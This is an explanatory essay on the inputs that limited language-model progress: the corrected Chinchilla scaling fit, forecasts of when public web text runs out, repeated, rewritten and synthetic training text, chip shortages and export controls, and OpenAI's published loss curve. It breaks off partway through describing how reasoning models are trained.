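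The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, noticed that the original estimates had impossibly small margins of error, which would have required about 600,000 training runs. They reconstructed 240 of the data points from a graph and fitted the formula again. One of the original authors traced the problem to a fitting program that had stopped too early. Rounding β to 0.28 added to the error. The published constants imply that the best ratio is about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 for Chinchilla. The corrected fit, with E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, implies about 20.

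| | Gopher, published fit | Chinchilla, published fit | Gopher, corrected fit | Chinchilla, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter term | 0.052 | 0.083 | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Data term | 0.251 | 0.163 | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.993 | 1.937 | 2.000 | 1.974 |
| Fall in loss from doubling parameters | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| Fall in loss from doubling tokens | 0.044 | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.017 |

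The last two rows compare the effect of doubling parameters with that of doubling tokens. The comparison is fair because either change doubles the compute. On the corrected fit, doubling Gopher's tokens would have lowered its loss almost three times as much as doubling its parameters. For Chinchilla, the two effects are practically equal, as expected when a team divides its compute well between parameters and tokens.

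The corrected fit also cuts Chinchilla's predicted loss advantage over Gopher by more than half, from 0.057 to 0.026, but the advantage still matters in terms of compute. By the corrected formula, a model with about 47 billion parameters, trained on 890 billion tokens, would have matched Gopher's loss with half the compute. That reduction equals about ten months of growth at the pace Sevilla and colleagues found for the largest training runs. Megatron-Turing NLG used about 70% more compute than Gopher, but the formula predicts a loss only 0.005 lower.

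### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule, which sets how much the training program adjusts the weights at each step. The adjustments normally shrink towards the end of training, which lowers the loss. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for nearly all their models, and had used the loss partway through as the result for a shorter run. A model measured after 10 billion tokens had not yet reached the smaller adjustments, so its loss was higher than it would have been with a schedule that ended at 10 billion.

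Later work found other causes that mattered more. One was how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. A language model stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and they left this table out of N. In one of their small models, with two layers and 128 numbers per token, the table had about 6.4 million entries and the rest of the network only 0.4 million parameters. In a model like GPT-3, the table makes up less than half a percent of the total. Leaving it out therefore reduces the parameter count by a much larger fraction in small models than in large ones, so the best size seems to grow faster with compute than it does. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, applied this way of counting to Chinchilla's law at small model sizes and got an exponent close to Kaplan's 0.73.

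In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian and colleagues (2024) repeated the 2020 study's experiments with the same batch size and schedule, and left the network's last layer out of the parameter count. They got an exponent close to 0.88, the figure Kaplan and colleagues had found before they adjusted for batch size and lowered it to 0.73.

Part of the problem was the warm-up, an opening phase of training in which the steps start very small and grow. Kaplan and colleagues used a warm-up of 1.6 billion tokens for every model. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 50 million parameters needs only a billion tokens in all, so its training would end before the warm-up did. Training tiny models for longer therefore looked best with small computing budgets, which again made the best model size seem to rise too steeply as budgets grew. Once Porian and colleagues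 had shortened the warm-up, counted the last layer and tuned the settings separately for each model size, their results agreed with Hoffmann's. They did not need to reduce the step size carefully at the end of training, which was the explanation Hoffmann and colleagues had favoured.

These errors were largest in small models. Many of Kaplan and colleagues' runs had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of Hoffmann and colleagues' had more than 500 million. A larger budget for experiments might have exposed the mistake sooner, but someone also had to doubt the first result enough to repeat the work. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that Hoffmann and colleagues' revised advice holds up despite the problems with their original fit.

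### Had data become the real limit by 2022?

In July 2022, the blogger nostalgebraist worked through the published formula in a post called *chinchilla's wild implications*. The post argued that data had replaced model size as the limit on language models, and that the largest recent models were wastefully big.

For Gopher and the other large models of 2020 and 2021, both the published and corrected versions of the formula give a much larger gain from more tokens than from more parameters. But the published constants exaggerate the gap. They imply that even an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.941, slightly worse than Chinchilla's 1.937. On the corrected fit, a model with about 2.2 trillion parameters could match Chinchilla on 300 billion tokens, though it would need seven times Chinchilla's compute. The corrected fit also doesn't show that data was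 any scarcer than parameters for Chinchilla itself.

The D in the formula counts the tokens a model trains on, not all the text a laboratory owns, and training on each token takes compute. When DeepMind trained Gopher, it had about two trillion tokens that it didn't use, so another trillion would have made no difference. It lacked the knowledge of how to divide its compute. The engineering effort of the time also suggests that hardware was the scarcer input. Gopher's parameters and related training data took up 2.5 terabytes of memory, while each processor core had 16 gigabytes, so Rae and colleagues had to split the model across many chips.

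GPT-3 is a less clear case. On the corrected fit, the best use of its compute would have been a model with about 53 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, twice what Brown and colleagues had after filtering. They would have had to collect more text, filter less strictly or go through the text twice. Even so, a model with 105 billion parameters trained once on all 499 billion tokens would have achieved about two-thirds of the possible improvement. This estimate is rough because the formula ignores text quality and Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to a different text collection.

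More compute would have helped any of these teams. Ten times Chinchilla's compute, split just as well between model size and training text, would have lowered the predicted loss from 1.974 to about 1.92, twice the gain DeepMind got from correcting the split. Compute was therefore the limiting input for language models from 2018 to 2022. For the two years after Kaplan and colleagues' study, its mistaken advice about the split made the shortage worse. By the corrected formula, that advice wasted about half of Gopher's compute and about two-thirds of Megatron-Turing NLG's.

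Nostalgebraist's reading works better as a forecast. Ten times Chinchilla's compute would call for about 4.5 trillion tokens, nearly twice DeepMind's whole collection. In 2026, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues wrote in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that high-quality data, not compute, was the bottleneck. Laboratories also found a reason to go well beyond 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. The demand for text therefore grew faster than Hoffmann and colleagues' law implied.

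## Did the supply of web text run out?

Nothing companies have disclosed suggests they had used up the web's text by the end of 2025. The largest training sets they reported were about an eighth of the best estimate of usable public text. But those sets were growing far faster than the web, and the best text was scarce enough that laboratories bought it, reused it and had models rewrite it. How soon a shortage arrives depends on how much text exists and how much a model can learn from each token. Researchers revised both estimates several times between 2022 and 2026.

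### Counting the world's text

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much human text exists and when training sets would grow as large. The five estimates they combined for text of any quality ranged from about 96 trillion words, based on the size of Common Crawl, to about 146 quadrillion, which assumed that somebody recorded human speech. The combined estimate was about 740 trillion words, with a 90% interval that spanned a factor of a thousand. They thought a single rich company such as Google could probably get about 100 trillion.

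Developers preferred text that had already passed some filter, such as peer review, Wikipedia's editors or the votes of forum readers. To estimate how much such text existed, the group looked at three well-known training collections. About half of each was filtered web content, and most of the rest was books, scientific papers, code and news. They counted the world's digitised books, papers and public code, assumed that these would make up 30% to 50% of an ideal collection, and scaled up the count accordingly. They estimated a total of about 9 trillion words, growing by 4% to 5% a year.

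One projection of demand for training text extended the past trend, in which language datasets had doubled about every 16 months. The other projected the compute of future training runs and applied Hoffmann and colleagues' rule that the best number of training tokens grows with the square root of compute.

The group's summary of the work, *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), gave two projections. The median dates for exhausting high-quality text were mid-2024 and early 2024, and the 90% intervals together ran from early 2023 to late 2025. Text of any quality would last until about 2032 on one projection and 2040 on the other. Yet the group saw only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. Nobody had needed to use unlabelled data sparingly before, so the group expected there to be easy ways to use less of it.

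### Why the date moved from 2024 to 2028

Demand grew about as fast as the group had projected. The group's 9 trillion words equal roughly 10 trillion tokens, and in 2024 two models with published weights were trained on more than that: Databricks's DBRX, on 12 trillion tokens, and Meta's Llama 3, on 15 trillion. Alibaba reported using 18 trillion for Qwen2.5 later that year and about 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025. Other leading open models used fewer, with 14.8 trillion for DeepSeek-V3 and 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2.

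The earlier estimate of supply was too low. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, which summarises the 2024 revision of the paper, gives two reasons. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to train models better than curated books and papers did, and web pages are much more plentiful, so the estimated stock of good text grew fivefold. Experiments also showed that a model can train on the same text several times with little loss in performance, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five.

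| | 2022 forecast | 2024 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Text counted | High-quality text | Public text good enough to train on, allowing for repeated passes |
| Stock (tokens) | About 10 trillion | About 300 trillion (90% interval: 100 to 1,000 trillion) |
| Median date of full use | 2024 | 2028 |
| Interval for the date | 90%: 2023 to 2025 | 80%: 2026 to 2032 |

The new date depends on developers keeping to 20 tokens per parameter. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6 × N × D FLOP, so at that ratio D = √(20C/6). A run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which Villalobos and colleagues expected in 2028, would therefore take about 400 trillion tokens. With five times as many tokens per parameter, the stock would last until 2027, and with a hundred times as many, only until 2025. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version used about ten times as many, or roughly 200 tokens per parameter.

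The date when demand for web text outgrows the supply is not very sensitive to the size of the stock. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts growth at 3% a year for web text and fourfold a year for pretraining compute. Four times the compute calls for twice the tokens, so demand doubles each year. Starting from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in 2024, it would reach 240 trillion in 2028 and pass 300 trillion a few months later. Finding twice as much text would delay the date by one year, and ten times as much would delay it by a little over three. Slower growth in compute would delay it by more.

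Other forecasts are similar. *What o3 becomes by 2028* starts from a guess that 50 trillion tokens of Common Crawl are worth using. Five passes through them would provide enough data for a training run of about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, and fifteen passes would provide enough for about 5 × 10^28, with some loss of quality. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that natural text will run out around 2029.

### "We have but one internet"

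In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, who had trained AlexNet with Krizhevsky and later became OpenAI's chief scientist, told the NeurIPS conference that compute was growing but "the data is not growing, because we have but one internet" (Dastin, 2024, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*). He concluded that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end" and that models would have to generate new data themselves or compare several answers before giving one.

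In Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*, he also makes a stronger claim, calling training data the fossil fuel of AI and adding that "now we've run out". A news report that Low (2024) reposted quotes him as saying "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more", although he also thought existing data could take AI further.

The claim about growth is close to right, since 3% a year is tiny compared with a fourfold rise in compute. The claim that the text had run out is hard to reconcile with the published figures. The largest disclosed training set at the time held 18 trillion tokens, while DCLM-Pool, a public collection of raw Common Crawl text, held 240 trillion, though much of it was junk or duplicates. A year later, Sutskever himself described the shortage as still to come, telling Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview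 that pretraining would run out of data "at some point". He also mentioned signs that Google had found a way to get more out of pretraining.

His conclusion also needs a further premise, that nobody can get much more out of text they already have. Several groups have tested it.

### Reading the same text again

By 2022 most large language models were trained on their text only once, and some researchers advised against repeating it. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained about 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters to measure how much repetition hurts performance. They trained one 8.7-billion-parameter model on 178 billion different tokens, and another of the same size on four passes over 44 billion tokens. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher.

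They fitted a formula in which each further pass is worth a little less than the one before. If U is the number of different tokens and R the number of passes after the first, the text is worth as much as

D′ = U + 15U(1 − e^(−R/15))

fresh tokens. The constant 15 comes from their experiments.

| Passes | Worth in fresh text (multiples of U) | Average value per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
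| 4 | 3.7 | 93% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 66% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 37% |
| No limit | 16 | – |

Extra passes also use compute. With only 100 million unique tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues reached their lowest loss by using 20 to 60 times the usual number of parameters and making 20 to 60 passes over the text. This took about 7,000 times the compute of an ordinary run on the same text. Compute can therefore substitute for text, but each further gain soon requires much more compute.

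Program code also added to the supply of training data. The group replaced up to half of the English text with Python code, and average scores on 19 language tasks did not fall. They concluded that a developer could double a collection by adding code, train on it four times, and do about as well as with eight times the text.

### When a filter leaves too little

Repetition changes how strictly a developer should filter. Discarding three quarters of a collection loses little if four passes through the remainder are almost as good as fresh text. In one test, Muennighoff and colleagues kept only the quarter of their documents that a language model trained on Wikipedia could predict best. They went through it almost twice, and scores rose. A second filter, which removed every document sharing a long string of characters with another, left only 21 billion of 178 billion tokens, and four passes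 through those gave no improvement. Both filters worked better on a noisier collection.

Their formula gives a rough estimate of when a filter is too strict. If a developer keeps a tenth of the text and makes ten passes over it, each token is worth on average about 78% of a fresh one. To break even, the filtered text has to be about 1.3 times as useful per token as the unfiltered text. If the developer keeps a fortieth and makes forty passes, it has to be 2.7 times as useful.

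The best filter therefore depends on the size of the training run. DataComp-LM filtered the 240 trillion tokens of DCLM-Pool down to about 4 trillion. A run of 15 trillion tokens needs roughly four passes through the filtered text, which is almost as good as training on new text. A run of 60 trillion needs 15 passes, which are worth only about 40 trillion new tokens, and at that point some of the discarded pages would probably teach the model more than another pass through the good ones. A laboratory can therefore be short of good text even when it has trillions of unused tokens.

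### Using more compute to need less text

Kim and colleagues asked how well a model could do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens of web text. With standard settings, making more passes over the text or adding parameters eventually led to overfitting and worse results, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

The main remedy was much stronger weight decay, an old technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. This makes it harder for a network to memorise its examples. Developers usually set the strength to 0.1, copying earlier models, but the best setting for the larger models was 3.2. With this change, loss kept falling as the models grew, and extrapolating the trend gave a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model.

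Training several smaller models and averaging their predictions, a method called ensembling, worked even better. The group used copies of a 300-million-parameter model that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training text. Three copies together beat 3.43. The limit as the number of copies grew was 3.34, or 3.27 when the group let each copy overfit a little more. One explanation is that each copy picks up different regularities in the text, so their average covers more of them.

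Kim and colleagues estimated that an ensemble of many large copies could match the standard recipe with 5.17 times less text. The standard recipe already included the best number of passes over the text, so this saving comes on top of the gain from repetition. A single small model trained to imitate eight copies kept 83% of the benefit of ensembling, so the final model need not take much compute to run.

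These gains are large, but Llama 3's training set was 75,000 times the size of this one. The limits are also extrapolated from a few model sizes to an infinitely large model. If a fivefold saving held at full scale, web text would last more than two years longer at the growth rates above.

Two studies from 2026 revised the formulas for repeated text. In Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, an extra pass can become worthless but never harmful. In their experiments, loss sometimes rose after too many passes, but they left most of those runs out of the fit. Lovelace and colleagues added a penalty for overfitting to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. In its simplest version, the penalty is proportional to R × N/U, where R is the number of extra passes and N/U is the number of parameters per different token. They then trained the model that was best according to each formula for 500 million tokens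 and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. The table measures error as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, counting repeats as fresh text | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

Muennighoff and colleagues had advised putting most additional compute into more passes over the same data. Based on the newer evidence, a developer with plenty of compute should instead build a larger model and make fewer passes. Strong weight decay cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%, which again changes the best balance between model size and passes.

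Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found a different fault in the older formula. Hoffmann and colleagues' version adds separate terms for parameters and text, which implies that a shortage of text harms a small model as much as a large one. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the harm grew with model size. Parameters and text are therefore stronger complements than the older formula allows, and its estimates of the harm to large models may be too low.

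Xu and colleagues also trained the model on copies of each passage with random words hidden, as well as on the original. Even with strong weight decay, this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much text. Earlier studies had found that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a passage, coped better with scarce text than ordinary models. Xu and colleagues found the same with standard weight decay, where the diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the advantage disappeared, and the ordinary model reached 3.42 against 3.48 for the diffusion model.

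### Rewritten and machine-made text

Paying people to write more is not a realistic way to increase the stock of text. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing full time for a year would produce about 70 trillion words, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Language models generate text far more cheaply, and OpenAI's were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year.

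One cautious use of this capacity is to have a model reword text that people wrote. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, trained models with 400 million to 2 billion parameters on a tenth of the text that Hoffmann and colleagues' rule calls for. Their procedure, SynPro, works in rounds:

1. A small language model rewrites every document, either in other words or in another form, such as a question and its answer. The new versions join the originals in the training set.
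2. The main model trains on this set until it stops improving.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the rewriting model. It earns rewards for well-written text, for staying faithful to the source, and for covering what the main model has not yet learned.
4. The adjusted rewriter produces a fresh set of versions, and training resumes.

After about three rounds, the procedure made the original text worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much as plain repetition did. The two larger models also outperformed models trained on an equivalent amount of fresh text.

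That last result calls for some caution, because the rewriting model had trained on far more text than the few billion tokens in the experiment. Some of that knowledge may have entered the rewritten text, although the reward for faithfulness was meant to prevent this. Yu and Xiong also measured success with nine sets of test questions, and a model trained on questions and answers may score higher on such tests without having gained knowledge.

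The main objection to training on machine-made text is model collapse. A model trained on another model's output learns from only a sample of what that model could write. If one in a thousand of the first model's documents mentions some rare subject, and the next model trains on a thousand of them, there is a 37% chance that none of those thousand mentions it. In that case the next model won't learn about the subject, and neither will models trained on its output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2023 that over several generations the output becomes more uniform and less like human writing. Other researchers found that loss falls more slowly with additional machine-made text than with human text.

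There are good replies, though they don't cover every case. Collapse is worst when each generation of models replaces the human text with its own output. Keeping the original documents preserves the rare subjects, and several studies cited by Villalobos and colleagues found that mixing human and machine-made text avoids much of the damage. Yu and Xiong kept their original documents, and the rewritten text did not narrow towards a few typical forms. In mathematics, programming and games, a program can also check each output and discard the wrong ones, which adds information that the model did not have. AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system for geometry problems, learned entirely from machine-made examples.

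Ordinary prose has no such check. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) notes that purely machine-made training sets still often do worse than mixtures that include some human text. Machine-made text can therefore greatly extend the supply of human text, but it has not replaced it.

### Text that exists but is off limits

A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated programs not to copy the site's pages, or put the pages behind a login. Some owners sell access instead. In June 2024, PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out* described deals in which AI companies paid for posts from the forum site Reddit and for news articles.

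Such restrictions limit who may use text, not how much of it exists, and a laboratory that copied a site before the owner closed it may still hold the old pages. Data Stewards' *AI summer, data winter* similarly argues that access to good data is shrinking, above all for organisations without large resources. A university group could therefore find text scarce in a year when a company with licences did not. In the terms Santos and Hani used for workers, the text is present but in the wrong place, and the remedy is a contract or a change in the law.

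Much more text has never been public. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging services each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Adding both to a high estimate for the web would delay exhaustion by only about a year and a half. Using this text would also violate the privacy of the people who wrote it, and rival companies own different parts of it.

### A scarce input with many substitutes

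By 2026 people were working hard to get round the shortage of text, which is one sign that text was a limiting input. Companies were paying for new material. Forethought reports that OpenAI hired former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples, and that Scale AI, a firm that supplies labelled data, moved from crowd workers to credentialed experts.

These purchases are weak evidence about the supply of web text in general, because most of the money went toward the quality and coverage of data rather than its quantity. Forethought separates these three, with coverage meaning the range of skills the data demonstrates. The web holds many finished spreadsheets but few records of an expert building one step by step, and another ten trillion tokens of ordinary pages would not fill that gap.

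Budgets also suggest that data was not yet the bottleneck. When Epoch AI published its revised forecast, the leading laboratories were spending far more on compute than on data, and Epoch AI expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most web text was free.

Most of the workarounds for scarce text worked, at least in small models. Training on the same text four times was almost as good as using new text. Better regularisation and rewriting the text each appear to make a given amount go several times further, though their gains may overlap. A shortage of text therefore looks like a soft limit that raises the compute and effort needed for each improvement but doesn't stop progress. Forethought concludes that limited high-quality text made progress in 2025 slower than it would otherwise have been, but that new methods such as reinforcement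 learning kept up the overall pace. That is a judgement, because nobody can observe how fast progress would have been with more text.

The laboratories with the strongest models could settle part of the question, but they do not publish their training data. Villalobos and colleagues therefore had to infer the size of GPT-4's training set from an outside estimate of its compute. They arrived at about 13 trillion tokens by assuming that OpenAI followed Hoffmann and colleagues' rule. Outsiders do not know how much of the text used to train later models was new, repeated or machine-generated. Even a full count would leave some doubt, because a laboratory that goes through its best text ten times may have nothing else worth using, or may have plenty of ordinary pages that improve its models less than repetition does.

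## What limited the leading models from 2023 to 2025?

The leading models improved a great deal between 2023 and 2025, but at OpenAI little of the improvement came from pretraining. Its base models, which have been through pretraining only, were hardly better at predicting code at the end of 2025 than in 2023. OpenAI didn't publish these figures until November 2026, so people at the time had to work out what was limiting progress without them. Some blamed a shortage of chips, others blamed a shortage of text, and by 2025 others were short of tasks for reinforcement learning (RL). The evidence suggests that until late 2024 the American laboratories mostly lacked a way to get more out of the models they already had.

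### Chips in 2023

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off a rush to buy Nvidia's H100, then the fastest graphics processor on sale for training. Nvidia's quarterly revenue from data centres rose from $4.3 billion in the three months to April 2023 to $18.4 billion in the three months to January 2024, and its gross margin rose from about 65% to 76%. Even at prices this far above cost, buyers waited months, as one would expect if chips were the limiting input. In September 2023 the chairman of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, said that it could meet only about 80% of demand for the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory.

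Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that the company was so short of graphics processors that it would be better off if people used its products less. He was referring to chips for running models, not training them. GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, before demand for chips surged, so the shortage can't have held that model back. It may well have delayed later models, because customers and researchers were competing for the same machines.

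Google designs its own AI chips and depended much less on Nvidia, but this did not give it a lead in 2023. Its largest model, Gemini Ultra, only roughly matched GPT-4 when Google announced it that December, although Epoch AI estimates that its training used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice as much as GPT-4's. This suggests that chips were not the main limit, but the comparison is not clean because Google was also merging two laboratories that year.

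By late 2024 the price of renting an H100 had fallen from as much as $8 an hour to around $2, which shows that the general shortage had eased. The drop is weaker evidence that it had eased for the leading laboratories, which wanted tens of thousands of chips wired together in one place.

### DeepSeek and the export controls

US export controls come closer to an experiment, because they restricted the chips available to Chinese laboratories and left the other inputs mostly unchanged. In October 2022 the US government banned sales to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100. The rule covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia began selling China the H800. It matched the H100's arithmetic speed for training but had less than half its link speed. A second rule in October 2023 banned the H800 too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about a seventh of the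 H100's arithmetic speed.

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund, had access to about 10,000 A100s bought before the first ban. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business site 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been a problem for the company, but the ban on advanced chips was. He also estimated that the best Chinese laboratories needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result. He attributed one doubling to weaker model designs and training methods, and the other to learning less from their data.

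DeepSeek's engineers went to great lengths to get round the restrictions. Their report on the V3 model, from December 2024, describes several workarounds:

- **Using part of the network at a time.** V3 has 671 billion parameters, but each token passes through only 37 billion of them. The network chooses which "experts", or sub-networks, to use for each token.
- **Coarser numbers.** Much of the arithmetic used numbers stored in 8 bits instead of 16, which saves time and memory.
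- **Less traffic between machines.** The engineers let each token visit experts on at most four machines. They also set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to handle communication while the rest calculated.

The first two would save compute on any chip. The third dealt with slow communication, the H800's particular weakness.

DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 H800 chips for about two months. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, trained earlier in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token. V3 equalled or beat it on most of the tests DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek estimated the cost of renting the chips for V3's training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

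Better methods could therefore make up for a good deal of missing compute. It is harder to tell how much the ban held DeepSeek back, because the H800 is a decent chip and V3 does not show what a laboratory could do with poor ones. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a supporter of the controls, argued in January 2025 that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, at about the cost expected from the normal pace of improvement.

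Later evidence supports Liang. Chips still limited DeepSeek even after its engineers had found many ways to use fewer of them. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's for training. That December, DeepSeek's report on V3.2 acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models and attributed the gap to its smaller training compute.

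### What the GPT-4.5 team said

By contrast, OpenAI's staff no longer saw compute as the main limit on GPT-4.5, then the company's largest model, which was released in February 2025. In a conversation OpenAI published that April, Alex Paino, who helped build the model, told Sam Altman that the company had mainly been short of compute up to GPT-4, but that some kinds of data had become the tighter limit with GPT-4.5. Altman said that OpenAI was no longer compute-constrained on the best models it could produce, and that he didn't think the world had taken this in.

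His colleague Daniel Selsam explained why. The Transformer uses compute very productively, but it can learn only so much from a given body of text. Compute grows faster than text, so text eventually becomes the bottleneck. Getting past it takes new algorithms that can use more compute to learn more from the same text.

The OpenAI staff had just finished the company's biggest training run and were well placed to know, but they were talking about pretraining one very large model. In February, Altman had said that GPT-4.5 would reach most paying users late because OpenAI was out of graphics processors. The company could be short of both data for training the model and chips for running it. Selsam's explanation also leaves open whether the missing input was data or methods, because either more text or a better algorithm would have relieved the shortage.

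OpenAI's team judged GPT-4.5 by its loss on internal code, which they had kept out of the training data. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the team no longer trusted public tests because the questions were often already in the web data used to train models.

### A loss curve that was almost flat

OpenAI published a series of such measurements in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted laboratories to use loss as a common measure of how fast they were progressing. He wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing them.

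The series gives the log-perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity is another name for the loss that pretraining reduces. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the series for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times.

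A fall of 0.022 raises the typical probability the model gives to the right token by about 2%, since e^0.022 is 1.022, and a fall of 0.156 raises it by 17%. At the later rate, OpenAI would have made the progress of the slow period, which lasted a little over three years, in less than six months.

It is tempting to read the flat stretch as the moment when pretraining ran out of text, but there are several reasons not to.

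Loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, partly because of which models OpenAI chose to release. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that these two models have similar losses on code although almost three years separate them, while GPT-4.5 scores about as well as GPT-5.5, a model from 2026. OpenAI could therefore get a clearly lower loss in early 2025 by training a bigger model, but it then went back to base models that predicted code less well.

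Anthropic's loss did not stall in the same way. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Techkoll, METR compared the two companies and found that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat, and that Anthropic's also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The companies used different test data, so their loss levels aren't comparable. But both could draw on much the same web, so if a lack of text had stopped progress in pretraining, it should have done so at both companies.

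The amount of text on the web grows by only a few percent a year, which can't explain a sevenfold acceleration in the fall, but better use of that text might. In Patel and Han's small-scale tests, improvements in public training data between 2019 and 2025 saved more compute than improvements in the models did. Most of a laboratory's work on data is choosing, cleaning and rewriting text, not finding more of it.

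In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute in quick succession. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the model of that month as two years of research coming to fruition. gw presents this as the explanation that others have to beat, without claiming that it is definitely true. If it is right, the missing input in 2024 and 2025 was engineering know-how, and more chips or text would not have helped much without it.

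OpenAI's chart can't settle this question because it doesn't show how much compute each model used. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same plot with training compute on the x-axis, which would show whether the later models were just bigger training runs or learned more from each operation.

The flat stretch might also be partly an illusion. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, is concerned that the graph's shape comes from how OpenAI took the measurements. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but concedes that it is possible, since OpenAI admits that the test sample is small. It also points out that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this.

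Suppose, for illustration, that a model has an average loss of 0.50 per token on a 1,000-token file, for a total of 500. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 950 tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well still has a total loss of 500, but its average rises to 500/950, or 0.526. That increase of 0.026 would cancel more than a year of progress at the slow rate. A tokenizer change in 2024 could therefore have made the early part of the curve look too flat, but it wouldn't produce a steep fall two years later.

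The curve is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled, but it does little to show that a lack of text was the cause. A scarcity of good data could still have made larger runs like GPT-4.5 poor value for money, as GPT-4.5's builders thought.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI's products kept improving while its pretraining barely changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o, released in May 2024, with o3, released in April 2025. The two models had almost equal losses after pretraining, but o3 has a capability score of 149, against 127 for GPT-4o. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

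A reasoning model such as o3 writes out a long stretch of working before it answers. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024 without publishing the details of its training. DeepSeek published a procedure for its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. Its core is simple:

1. A program gives the model a problem with a known answer, such as a competition question in mathematics, and the model writes several solutions.
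2. The program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
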